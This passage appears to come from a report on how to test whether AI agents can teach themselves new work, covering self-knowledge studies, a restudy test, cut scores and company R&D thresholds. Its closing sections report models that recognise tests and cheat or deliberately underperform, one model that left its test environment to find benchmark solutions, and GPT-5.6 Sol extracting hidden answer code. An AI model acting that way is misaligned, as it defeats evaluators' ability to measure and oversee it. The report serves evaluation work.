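Tests of factual knowledge give more recent evidence of how models act when they are unsure. AA-Omniscience, a test from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, lets a model decline to answer and penalises wrong guesses. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed at, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Claude Fable 5.2 got more of the facts right in November than GPT-6.2 Astra. But that ranking doesn't show how often either model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, and a model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less.

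Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports that on an older version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, at 67%, and MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Artificial Analysis says it removed questions that had become too easy in October, so these figures aren't comparable with current ones.

A model can reach a rate as low as 1% without good self-knowledge by declining almost everything, much as DeepSeek R1 withdrew almost everything. To tell caution from self-knowledge, a tester also needs to know how often the model declines questions it could have answered.

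### Self-knowledge or general knowledge

A model can have good sensitivity without knowing anything about itself. A teacher who has never met Tracy can predict that she will do better at adding fractions than at dividing them. A model may judge its own answers the same way, using a general idea of which questions are hard.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for self-knowledge specific to each model. They gave 20 models questions from six benchmarks and, before each attempt, asked the model whether it could answer the question. Then they compared the models in pairs. If one model said yes and the other said no, the first should have been more likely to succeed. It was only slightly more likely to, and this advantage disappeared when the two models had similar overall accuracy, except on one mathematics benchmark.

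Moran and Whiting also asked selected models about each question 20 times and compared their answers with the average judgement of all the models. The average predicted a model's success about as well as the model itself did, or better. On general-knowledge questions, Claude 3 Haiku predicted its own success with an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the average. GPT-4o scored 0.73, also compared with 0.75 for the average.

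The comparison with the group is slightly unfair because averaging many judgements cancels out individual mistakes, so the group could beat a model that did know something about itself. The pairwise comparison doesn't have this problem and is better evidence. The models ranged from old ones like Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the result may not hold for the newest models.

Models' predictions of their own behaviour show much the same pattern. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would do things such as give in when a user wrongly corrected them. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated only 0.24 on average with what they did. When the same models answered the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves matched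 a model's behaviour better still, with a correlation of 0.35.

Other experiments have had conflicting results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even though the other models had been trained on records of that behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage of this kind in models trained to explain behaviour.

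There may also have been little model-specific self-knowledge to find. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in which subjects were difficult for a model was specific to that model. If all models struggle with the same subjects, knowledge of what is hard for models in general predicts a model's own difficulties nearly as well as self-knowledge would.

This changes when an agent studies something new. After a week studying an invented format, the agent knows things that no other model knows, and it may have misread pages that another copy would have read correctly. It can't identify those pages from a general idea of what is hard.

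### Consistency and accuracy

Training can make a model's confidence match its accuracy better, but the model may learn to recognise something other than whether it is right. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.04. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that weren't in the training questions.

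On questions similar to the training questions, the trained confidence followed accuracy closely. On more distant questions, it followed *output consistency*, which is how concentrated the model's answers are:

consistency = 1 − *H* / ln *M*

*H* is the entropy of the model's answers, the same measure of spread used for choices of potion, and *M* is the number of options. If a model spreads its probability evenly over four options, its consistency is 0. If it puts 95% on one option and 5% on another, its consistency is 0.86, whether or not the more likely answer is correct.

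For example, after one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained on medical questions, its confidence on new medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. After training on arithmetic, where the new questions closely resembled the old ones, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

Consistent answers are a reasonable clue that a learner knows something, because people and models usually give varied answers when they don't. Yax and colleagues cite evidence that people's confidence in what they see also follows consistency more closely than accuracy. But consistency is misleading when a learner makes the same mistake every time. For example, an agent that has written "days since 1 January 1970" in its notes will confidently give that starting date in every session, even if the format counts from another date. The experiment used small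 models that answered without reasoning, so a larger model that works through the problem might notice something odd.

A tester can measure how much an agent relies on the consistency of its answers to judge its own understanding by planting a few rules that contradict common practice. The tester asks 20 copies of the agent about each rule and picks out the rules that nearly all the copies get wrong in the same way. If the agent is as confident about these rules as about the ones it gets right, its confidence probably reflects how consistent its answers are.

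### Trying the problem as a check

The exception in Moran and Whiting's study arose because models trained to reason often solved the mathematics benchmark problem when asked whether they could, and then based their confidence on the attempt. Moran and Whiting call this a workaround because they wanted to know whether a model can assess its abilities without using them.

Trying a problem is a good way for a learner to check its understanding. If Tracy wants to know whether she can divide fractions, she should divide some. People judge their own understanding better after testing themselves because the attempt shows them what they can do. A tester therefore shouldn't mark an agent down for opening ten sample files instead of judging by introspection how well it understands them.

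Attempting tasks can't entirely replace the agent's own judgement of what it understands. Attempts take time, and an agent with a thousand rules to learn can't test itself thoroughly on all of them, so it needs a quick estimate of where it is weak to decide what to test first. It also needs a way to mark its attempts that doesn't depend on its own notes. If it misreads the rule for checksums, then uses the same notes to write and mark a quiz, it will get full marks. Testing the rule on a real file with a known checksum would expose the mistake. If the agent has no such file, it can ask another copy of itself to reread the page and derive the rule independently, but this is a weaker check because both copies may make the same error.

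The tester should therefore record two predictions from the agent, one made quickly without attempting any problems and one made after the agent has tested itself however it likes. The difference shows how much the agent learned about itself from the self-test. An agent whose quick predictions are poor can still be a competent learner if it knows it has to check.

An attempt may also contain useful evidence that the agent's stated confidence leaves out. Moran and Whiting built a simple program that counted features of a model's reasoning about its confidence, including words like "maybe" and "wait". On three of the six benchmarks, the program predicted success better than the model's own judgement did. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their effort, ability, understanding and confidence after each task. The best of the other three ratings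 predicted failure better than confidence did, by an average of about 7 to 10 points on a 100-point AUC scale. They picked the best rating for each model after seeing the results, so the gain is probably somewhat smaller in practice. Still, a question about how much effort a task took is easy to add to a test.

### Knowledge the agent has just acquired

Nearly all these tests cover things the model learned in training. *MIRROR* (2026), another benchmark, also tests whether models act on what they know about their own abilities, but this is different from tracking their progress during study. The learning questions in Cacioli's battery are more relevant because they use invented words. However, the model can see the necessary information when it answers, so these questions don't show whether an agent knows, days after studying, which pages it understood.

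Park and colleagues came closer in one experiment. Training a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on half of a set of questions about invented events raised its accuracy on the whole set from about 1% to 52%. They also asked the model whether it knew each answer and measured its sensitivity with a version of *d′*, counting a claim to know as a hit when the answer was right and a false alarm when it was wrong. The model in the worked example for Cacioli's battery, which kept 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, would score about 1.3 on this measure.

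Learning the facts didn't help the model recognise what it had learned. Its score was 0.23 before and 0.20 after. Park and colleagues then trained it to judge its knowledge of ordinary trivia, and its score on the invented events rose to 0.65, although it had never been trained to judge its knowledge of those.

This is encouraging because it suggests that a model can learn to check its knowledge in one subject and apply the skill to a new one. But the model may partly have recognised questions it had trained on, which isn't the same as knowing that it can answer them. The experiment also used only one small model, whose weights the researchers changed. An agent that learns by taking notes has an advantage over that model because it can reread its notes, but it can't tell from them alone whether it copied the rule correctly.

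### A restudy test

A better test would give the agent new material, ask what it has learned, and let it act on the answer. For the invented file format, the test could work like this:

1. The tester writes 60 rules, each on its own short page. Some look conventional but aren't, such as dates that count from 1987, and others look strange but are easy to apply.
2. The agent reads the pages, with too little time to master them all. The tester then ends the session and removes the pages, but leaves the agent its notes.
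3. In a fresh session, the agent predicts its chance of applying each rule correctly to a new file.
4. The tester gives files for all 60 rules to ten copies of the agent. A rule counts as learned if at least nine copies apply it correctly. The original agent doesn't see the results.
5. The original chooses 15 rules to restudy and gets those pages back for a fixed time.
6. The tester repeats the test with new files, again in a fresh session.

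Suppose the agent predicts that it has learned 45 rules and has really learned 36. It is overconfident by nine rules, or 15 percentage points. Of the 15 rules it restudies, 12 are among the 24 it hadn't learned and three are among the 36 it had. The tester can score this choice in the same way as a withdrawn answer:

restudy difference = share of unlearned rules restudied − share of learned rules restudied

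The score is 50% minus 8%, or 42 percentage points. An agent that picks at random will average zero. With only 15 places for 24 unlearned rules, the maximum is 63 points, and this agent scored about two-thirds of that.

The tester also needs to know whether the restudy helped. Other copies of the agent, with the same notes and the same amount of time, restudy either 15 random rules or 15 that the tester picks using the hidden results. If every restudied rule is then learned, the copies with random rules gain six on average, the agent gains 12 and the copies with the tester's picks gain 15. The choice score used for learning goals is (12 − 6) / (15 − 6), also 0.67. In practice, some rules may be too hard to learn in the time available, and restudying those wastes time even though the agent hasn't learned them. An agent with a good restudy difference but a poor choice score has probably picked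 too many rules of this kind.

Comparing the predictions, the hidden results and the restudy choices helps to explain a poor score:

| Do the predictions match the results? | Does the agent restudy what it predicts it will get wrong? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It can check its understanding and act on it |
| Yes | No | It monitors well but doesn't use the information |
| No | Yes | It acts sensibly on mistaken beliefs about what it knows |
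| No | No | It has trouble with both, or chooses for a reason it hasn't stated |

To separate self-knowledge from general knowledge, the tester asks a second model to predict the agent's results. The second model first sees only the 60 pages. If its predictions are as good as the agent's, the agent may just be guessing which rules are hard. Next, the second model also sees the agent's notes. If it now matches the agent, the useful information is in the notes. That is a good result for the agent, since its notes are part of it, but it doesn't show that the agent's own model has special access to what it knows.

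One run isn't enough, because with 24 unlearned and 36 learned rules, a restudy difference of 42 points has a margin of error of about 22 points. Ten runs on different formats would reduce this to about 7. The tester should leave out the request for predictions in some runs, in case asking changes what the agent restudies.

In this test, the agent judges its knowledge and chooses what to restudy because it is told to, so the results don't show whether it would do either unasked. A second version should leave those decisions to the agent. The tester gives it the pages, some sample files and a generous budget, and says only that it will need to get 54 of the 60 rules right in a later session. Each time the agent stops or moves to a new group of pages, the tester saves a copy of the agent and tests the copy. The agent has stopped too early if it knows 36 rules and has half its budget left, and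 too late if it spends another day rereading after mastering all 60.

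## Deciding whether the threshold has been crossed

By this stage, a tester may have a choice score for the agent's goals, success rates for finding and using sources, and a restudy difference. These scores measure separate abilities, so the tester has to use complete episodes of learning to judge whether the agent is a self-directed learner. The ability might also build up gradually, so the tester should ask whether there is a threshold before looking for when the agent crossed it.

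### Sudden and gradual ability

In the early 2020s, researchers noticed that some abilities seemed to be missing in small language models and present in large ones, with little in between. They called these *emergent abilities*. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mainly from the scoring. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, then

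accuracy ≈ *p*ᴸ

With ten tokens, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts accuracy from 0.1% to 3%, which hardly shows on a graph. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts accuracy to 35%. The two increases in *p* are equal, but the model seems to acquire the ability only during the second. Small tests make the change look even more sudden, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

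Schaeffer and colleagues used arithmetic tests on the GPT-3 family of models to check whether a sudden jump in ability could come from how the ability is measured. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance rose steadily instead of jumping. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that people had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give an answer either full credit or none.

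Others replied that some jumps still appear under a fairer score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two multiple-choice tests, performance began to climb only once a model's error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level, even when the score was the probability the model gave to the right answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained to add numbers fell into two clusters, good and bad, under a continuous score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same moment in training. By contrast, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of thousands of models by Sun and Wang, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. These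 findings may be compatible, since a jump at one moment in one model's training could disappear in a comparison of thousands of different models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

Testers of self-directed learning don't have to settle this debate, but they do need to allow for the scoring effect. An episode at help level 0 consists of five successive decisions, and one bad decision can ruin it. If each decision independently goes well 60% of the time, the whole episode succeeds 8% of the time. The success rate rises to 33% at 80% per decision, and to 77% at 95%. A steep rise in successful episodes from one model to the next therefore wouldn't show that anything sudden had happened inside the models.

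The sudden change in the all-or-nothing score still reflects a real change in the agent's usefulness, because an agent that makes four good decisions and then studies from a false manual can't read the files. The tester should report complete successes together with the success rate for each decision, which will start rising earlier and give some warning. The size of an improvement is harder to judge. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse.

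If the ability grows gradually, someone has to decide where to set the threshold. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, written for the testing organisation ETS, say that there is no "true" cut score, or pass mark, that even a perfect panel could discover. Raising the pass mark fails more people who deserve to pass, and lowering it passes more who deserve to fail. For airline pilots, passing someone who deserves to fail is clearly the worse error. In schools, people disagree about which error is worse, and Zieky and Perie call this a matter of values.

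For agents, which error is worse depends on who will use the result. A company that plans to leave an agent alone with its files should worry most about passing an agent that can't teach itself. A safety evaluator wants to know when an agent may start acquiring abilities that nobody tested before release, so the worse error is to fail an agent that can teach itself. The company and the evaluator could reasonably reach opposite verdicts from the same results. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) suggests measuring the risk aversion of the people affected and converting it into a statistical confidence level, which makes the value judgement explicit but doesn't remove it.

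### Withdrawing help one decision at a time

The main test is a long episode of learning that the tester repeats with less and less help. It needs a number of unseen *domains*. Each domain is a body of unfamiliar work, such as processing files in an invented format, with a frozen library and a way to ask an expert. In each domain, the tester does the following:

1. Save the agent, and confirm that a copy can't do the work without studying.
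2. Show a new copy some sample work and let it study at help level 5, where an expert has made all five decisions.
3. End the session, and give the copy new work of the same kind with only its notes. It succeeds if it reaches the pass mark.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at level 4, then level 3, and so on down to level 0. Start from the saved agent each time, because a copy that had learned the format at one level would find it easy at the next.

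The tester then plots, for each help level, the share of domains in which the agent succeeded. The final work has to be the same at every level. Otherwise, an agent at level 0 could choose an easy subject and pass an exam on it.

Here are some invented results for 40 domains:

| Help level | Decision newly left to the agent | Successes out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 39 |
| 4 | Method | 38 |
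| 3 | Stopping point | 38 |
| 2 | Check | 37 |
| 1 | Sources | 27 |
| 0 | Goal | 26 |

Testing only at level 0 would have shown 26 successes and 14 failures without explaining the failures. The full table shows that most of the drop in successes occurs between levels 2 and 1, where the only change is that the agent picks its own sources. Suppose the agent succeeded at level 2 and failed at level 1 in 11 domains, and did the reverse in one. If picking its own sources made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The drop from 27 successes at level 1 to 26 at level 0 is too small to interpret.

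*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) uses a short version of this method. The benchmark has 142 questions about Australian medical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds for whom. Each of 28 models answered every question twice, once unaided and once with the text of the rule. On the questions suited to this comparison, there were 791 cases in which a model failed at least once. In 684 of them (86%), the model was wrong unaided and right with the rule, so it could apply the rule but hadn't recalled it. Ten of the models also answered with access to web search. All ten improved, to between 84% and 95% accuracy, so they could usually find the rule as well.

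Epstein points out that the supplied text was the exact passage behind the answer, which is better than a real search would provide. The same problem can arise at help level 5 if the expert's reading list leads straight to the answers. Withdrawing the list will then make the agent look worse at finding sources than it is.

The order in which the tester withdraws help can also obscure the agent's real weakness. An agent that has to collect its own sources may not know when to stop, and so gather more than it can finish reading. The tester can check by starting at level 0 and having an expert take over one decision at a time. If an expert's choice of sources alone raises the successes from 26 to about 36, sources were the problem. If no single decision helps much, the agent probably has trouble with several of them or with combining them.

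### Requiring every ability or averaging them

A tester with less money might test the abilities separately and combine the scores. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time at choosing goals, 80% at finding sources and 80% at checking its understanding. Its average is 80%, but if the three are independent, it succeeds at all of them only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. They probably aren't independent, and the joint rate could be anywhere from 40%, if the agent's failures never coincide, to 80%, if it fails at all three in the same difficult domains. The tester would have to run complete episodes to measure the joint rate.

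Zieky and Perie call a rule *conjunctive* if a candidate has to pass every part, and *compensatory* if a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. In their example, the pass marks are 26 for geometry and 30 for algebra. A student who scores 20 in geometry and 36 in algebra fails under the conjunctive rule but passes under the compensatory one. They think compensation makes sense in many school subjects, but not in a test for people learning English, where reading well doesn't make up for being unable to speak.

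Self-directed learning is more like the English test, since excellent notes don't make up for choosing a useless subject. But under a conjunctive rule, which requires a pass on every part, the least reliable part can decide the result, so the tester has to measure every part well.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, takes the averaging approach further than most. The name comes from Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can extract. Chojecki scores an agent from 0 to 1 on ten dimensions, including planning, memory and self-revision, and combines them in a weighted geometric mean:

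*C* = (*x*₁^*w*₁ × *x*₂^*w*₂ × … × *x*₁₀^*w*₁₀)^(1/*W*)

Each *x* is a score, each *w* its weight, and *W* the sum of the weights. The index penalises uneven scores slightly more than an ordinary average does. With equal weights, an agent with nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.2 gets 0.77, where an ordinary average would give 0.83. Lowering the weak score to 0.01 gives an index of 0.57, and lowering it to 0 gives 0, although an agent that scores 0.01 for memory is hardly better than one that scores 0. Chojecki therefore also sets minimum scores for each level, such as 0.7 for planning and for memory at the third level. These minimums are Chojecki's own proposals, illustrated with synthetic experiments.

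The scale also has a *self-improvement coefficient*, the gain in the index per unit of resources:

κ = d*C* / d*R*

If an agent's index rises from 0.50 to 0.56 while it spends $300, κ is 0.0002 per dollar. Among other requirements for the second level, an agent needs a positive κ in at least one domain for at least seven days in a row. Relating improvement to cost is sensible, because an agent with unlimited money can improve very inefficiently. But κ misses whatever the index misses. Chojecki intends it to measure growth driven by the agent, yet the formula counts an operator's time as just another expense. An agent whose operator picks all its subjects could therefore have a high κ.

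The self-revision score depends on who did what. By default, a change to the system earns a third of its credit if the agent proposed it, up to a third if it was carried out automatically, and up to a third if it was checked automatically. An agent that only carries out and checks other people's proposals can still get two-thirds of the credit. That may be reasonable for measuring automation, but someone else chooses the goal every time.

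Some benchmarks combine the two rules. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary digital work, a task passes if its overall score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3 out of 5. The component minimum made little difference, but counting complete successes instead of averaging scores changed the ranking. Qwen Code running GPT-6 Sol came seventeenth of 19 by average score and eighth by pass rate. A tester of self-direction should also base the verdict on complete successes, and can use average scores to track the progress of agents that fail.

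### Setting the pass marks

The test needs two pass marks, one for how well the agent does the new work in each domain and one for the share of domains in which it succeeds.

Educational testers often set the first kind with the *Angoff method*. Each judge on a panel imagines a borderline candidate, the weakest who still deserves to pass, and estimates that candidate's chance of getting each question right. For a 50-question test on the file format, a judge might put the chance at 90% for reading a header, 60% for computing a checksum and 30% for repairing a damaged file. The sum of a judge's 50 estimates is that judge's pass mark, and the panel's pass mark is the average of its judges' marks. If three judges' marks are 33, 36 and 39, the agent needs 36 to pass.

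*Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls it practically impossible for judges to estimate how a barely acceptable candidate would do on each question. Zieky and Perie suggest a panel of 10 to 15 judges and recommend comparing their estimates with real test-takers' results. In *Insights into the Angoff method*, Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016) simulated 4,900 panels and found that about 15 judges with mixed expertise work best unless the test is short. A second round in which judges saw only each other's estimates made hardly any difference. The simulation assumed that a true pass mark exists, so it shows how well the judges' errors cancel out, but not whether real judges would aim at the right mark.

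For agents, the judges should imagine a person who is just competent enough to do the job, such as the weakest technician they would trust with the company's files, because nobody has enough experience with borderline self-directed agents to imagine one.

A *human baseline* also helps put the result in context. Burnell and colleagues propose testing only adults who have finished secondary school, giving them the same tasks, instructions and tools as the system, and reporting the percentage of them it outperforms. *HumanVQA* (2026) found that only 49 of 101 reports on tests of image understanding included a human baseline, and only one of those 49 gave a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to describe the participants and any differences in conditions, or to explain why a human comparison wasn't appropriate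 or feasible.

A human baseline for self-directed learning would be expensive, since testing one person in each of 40 domains would take 40 weeks of study. Giving people and agents equal time may not be fair either, because an agent can read a manual in seconds. Even so, a small baseline would be useful. If 35 of the 40 people succeed, an agent that succeeds in 26 domains is doing noticeably worse than they are. If only 15 succeed, the domains are hard, and requiring the agent to master half of them holds it to a higher standard than people meet. The baseline shouldn't automatically become the threshold, because an agent that learns less well than most people could still acquire an ability that its developer never tested.

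### A worked verdict

Suppose the tester announces in advance that the agent passes if, at help level 0, the lower end of the 95% interval for its success rate is above 50%. This rule roughly requires good evidence that the agent is more likely than not to teach itself an unfamiliar kind of work.

In the example, the agent succeeded in 26 of 40 domains, or 65%. The *Wilson interval*, which Epstein also uses, gives the range of true success rates that fit such a result:

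(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.65, *n* is 40, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 49.5% to 77.9%, so the agent narrowly fails. With one more success, the lower end would have been 52% and the agent would have passed.

Any rule with a cut-off has close cases like this, but the tester doesn't have to treat them as proof of inability. Under Epstein's rule, a model passes if its whole interval is above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the tester needs to ask more questions. The best model in the study, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 questions correctly. Its result was undecided because its interval ran from 87% to 96% and the threshold was 95%. If the model kept scoring at the same rate, the tester would need about 350 questions to show that it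 was below the threshold. The result for the agent with 26 successes is also undecided under this rule.

Epstein also reports two weaknesses that other testers should try to avoid. Epstein raised the threshold from 90% after seeing earlier results. The verdict was also fragile, because it would have changed from undecided to a fail if the answer key had been wrong on two of the questions the model got right. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes that when a score decides whether a system may be released, graders should reach an alpha of at least 0.80. This alpha measures agreement between graders, like the kappa used for coding traces, and isn't the Cronbach's alpha used for questionnaires.

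### How many domains, and how often

The number of domains determines how often the rule gets the answer right. This table shows the approximate chance of passing for agents with different true success rates:

| True success rate | 20 domains | 40 domains | 80 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| 65% | 25% | 44% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 98% | Over 99% |

Forty domains are enough to recognise an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, but an agent with a true success rate of 65% will fail the test more than half the time. If the tester wants to detect the weaker agent too, 80 domains would be a better choice.

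Repeating a domain is easier than inventing a new one, but it adds less information. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system can get wildly different results on the same complex task, so some repeats are necessary. However, an agent that fails once on encrypted files will probably fail on them again. If *r* is the correlation between runs in the same domain, then

effective number of domains = domains × repeats / (1 + (repeats − 1) × *r*)

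If results from runs in the same domain have a correlation of 0.5, three runs in each of 40 domains give about as much information as one run in each of 60 domains. Ten runs in each of four domains, 40 runs in total, give only about as much as one run in each of seven domains.

Three runs in 40 domains at all six help levels come to 720 episodes, which cost $216,000 at $300 each, not counting the cost of inventing the domains. The tester can begin with levels 0 and 5 for a third of the price. Level 0 shows whether the agent has crossed the threshold, and level 5 shows whether it can learn the material at all. If the gap between the two results is large, the levels in between are worth paying for to help explain it.

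A negative result goes out of date quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends retesting with each new model after agents fail at something. ByteDance's finding that gains within a two-hour run have been doubling about every three months also supports frequent retesting. The tester should also retest after a substantial change to the harness and after the agent has spent some months adding to its notes, since either can change what the agent can learn.

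Frequent retesting makes a lucky pass more likely. An agent with a true success rate of 50% passes a 40-domain test about 2% of the time, but over ten such tests it has about an 18% chance of passing at least once. Testers therefore need to confirm a first pass on new domains and keep the domains private. Epstein keeps 112 of the 142 questions unpublished.

### Errors in the verdict

An agent can fail because of a fault in the test. In Epstein's study, the company serving Gemma 4 31B rejected all 284 requests. Epstein left the model out, but counting the rejections as wrong answers would have given it a score of zero. An earlier version of the benchmark also marked correct answers wrong if their wording differed from the key, for example "the entire limb" instead of "entire_limb". After Epstein offered fixed options on the affected questions, cases where a model seemed unable to apply a rule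 fell from 168 to 77, although choosing from a list may also have been easier.

An agent's instructions can also make it score below its ability. The *International AI Safety Report* describes models that became much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. Evaluators use the term *under-elicitation* for a failure to bring out what a system can do. If failed runs tend to end with the budget exhausted, or the same tool error appears in many domains, the agent may be more capable than its score indicates. The tester can rerun the failed domains with twice the budget or a better harness. Some of these runs will succeed by luck, so the tester should also rerun the same domains with nothing changed and compare the results.

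A better harness can cause the opposite error if it makes decisions that the tester credits to the agent. One sign is that the agent succeeds as often at help level 0 as at help level 5 and follows the same routine in every domain. A very good agent could also show this pattern, so the tester has to remove the suspected instruction from the harness and run the test again. If the agent then chooses its goals badly, the original result belongs at help level 1. Chojecki requires a similar check before crediting an agent with an improvement: the improvement should disappear when the change that produced it is removed.

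Errors are hardest to detect when the model recognises the test. It might then try harder than usual, cheat, or deliberately do badly. The OpenAI model that left its test environment to look for a benchmark's solutions had evidently worked out that it was being tested. The test described here would be fairly easy to recognise, because few real jobs involve an invented file format and a library full of planted mistakes.

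Several signs can suggest that an agent is deliberately underperforming. It may mention an evaluation in its written reasoning. It may do worse on the test than on ordinary-looking work of the same difficulty, or fail easy questions while solving harder ones that depend on them. Its score may fall when testers tell it that a high score will lead to restrictions. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, and an agent that was good at underperforming would probably show none of them.

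If the tester has ruled out cheating and help from the harness, a pass is strong evidence of the ability, because an agent can't read files in an invented format by pretending to have learned it. A fail is weaker evidence that the agent lacks the ability, because the agent may have underperformed, so the tester should report it as a failure to reach the threshold with a particular model, harness, prompt and budget.

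## What current evaluations of AI self-improvement measure

AI companies already test whether their models could speed up AI research or take it over. An agent that could do this might build a better successor to itself, which developers call *recursive self-improvement*. These tests overlap with a test of self-directed learning, because a researcher, like a self-directed learner, has to pick a question, find material and check the result. But an agent can be very good at improving a model it is given without having decided that the model needed improving.

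### Company thresholds

Evaluators first worried about agents escaping. In 2023 METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated agents for *autonomous replication and adaptation*, the ability to get money and computing power, copy themselves to other machines and cope with new obstacles. Adaptation is close to self-directed learning because an agent working alone has to work out what it doesn't know. Company policies have since focused on models' ability to do AI research, and in 2025 OpenAI moved replication to a list of topics for further study.

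The three largest developers published these definitions in 2025:

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Fully automated AI research, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
| Google DeepMind | People have used the model to speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
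| Anthropic | The model can do all the work of a junior researcher who works remotely | AI progress that would normally take two years happens in one |

Companies revise these policies, so anyone who relies on a threshold should check its current wording. METR was still using OpenAI's 2025 version in June 2026.

The definitions are about how much work a model does or how fast the field moves. An agent that replaced a whole team would presumably have to choose research questions, but one could meet the speed thresholds while people chose every question.

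The companies accept several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, its July 2026 family of models, reports five tests of AI research skills and an outside evaluation by METR. OpenAI concluded that none of the models reached even the lower threshold. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also combines internal assessments with outside testing. Anthropic let METR examine its internal evidence on how much AI is speeding up its research.

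### METR's time horizon

The best-known outside measure is the *50% time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of mostly technical tasks, then ran models on the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve has roughly this form:

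*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *h* is 8 hours and *β* is 0.7, the model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. A horizon of 8 hours therefore doesn't mean someone can leave the model alone for a working day and expect good results.

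*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results with a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would be ten times longer in a year.

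The models did less well on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But they are improving at these kinds of tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

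The headline number can depend heavily on how evaluators treat cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
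|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to judge that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

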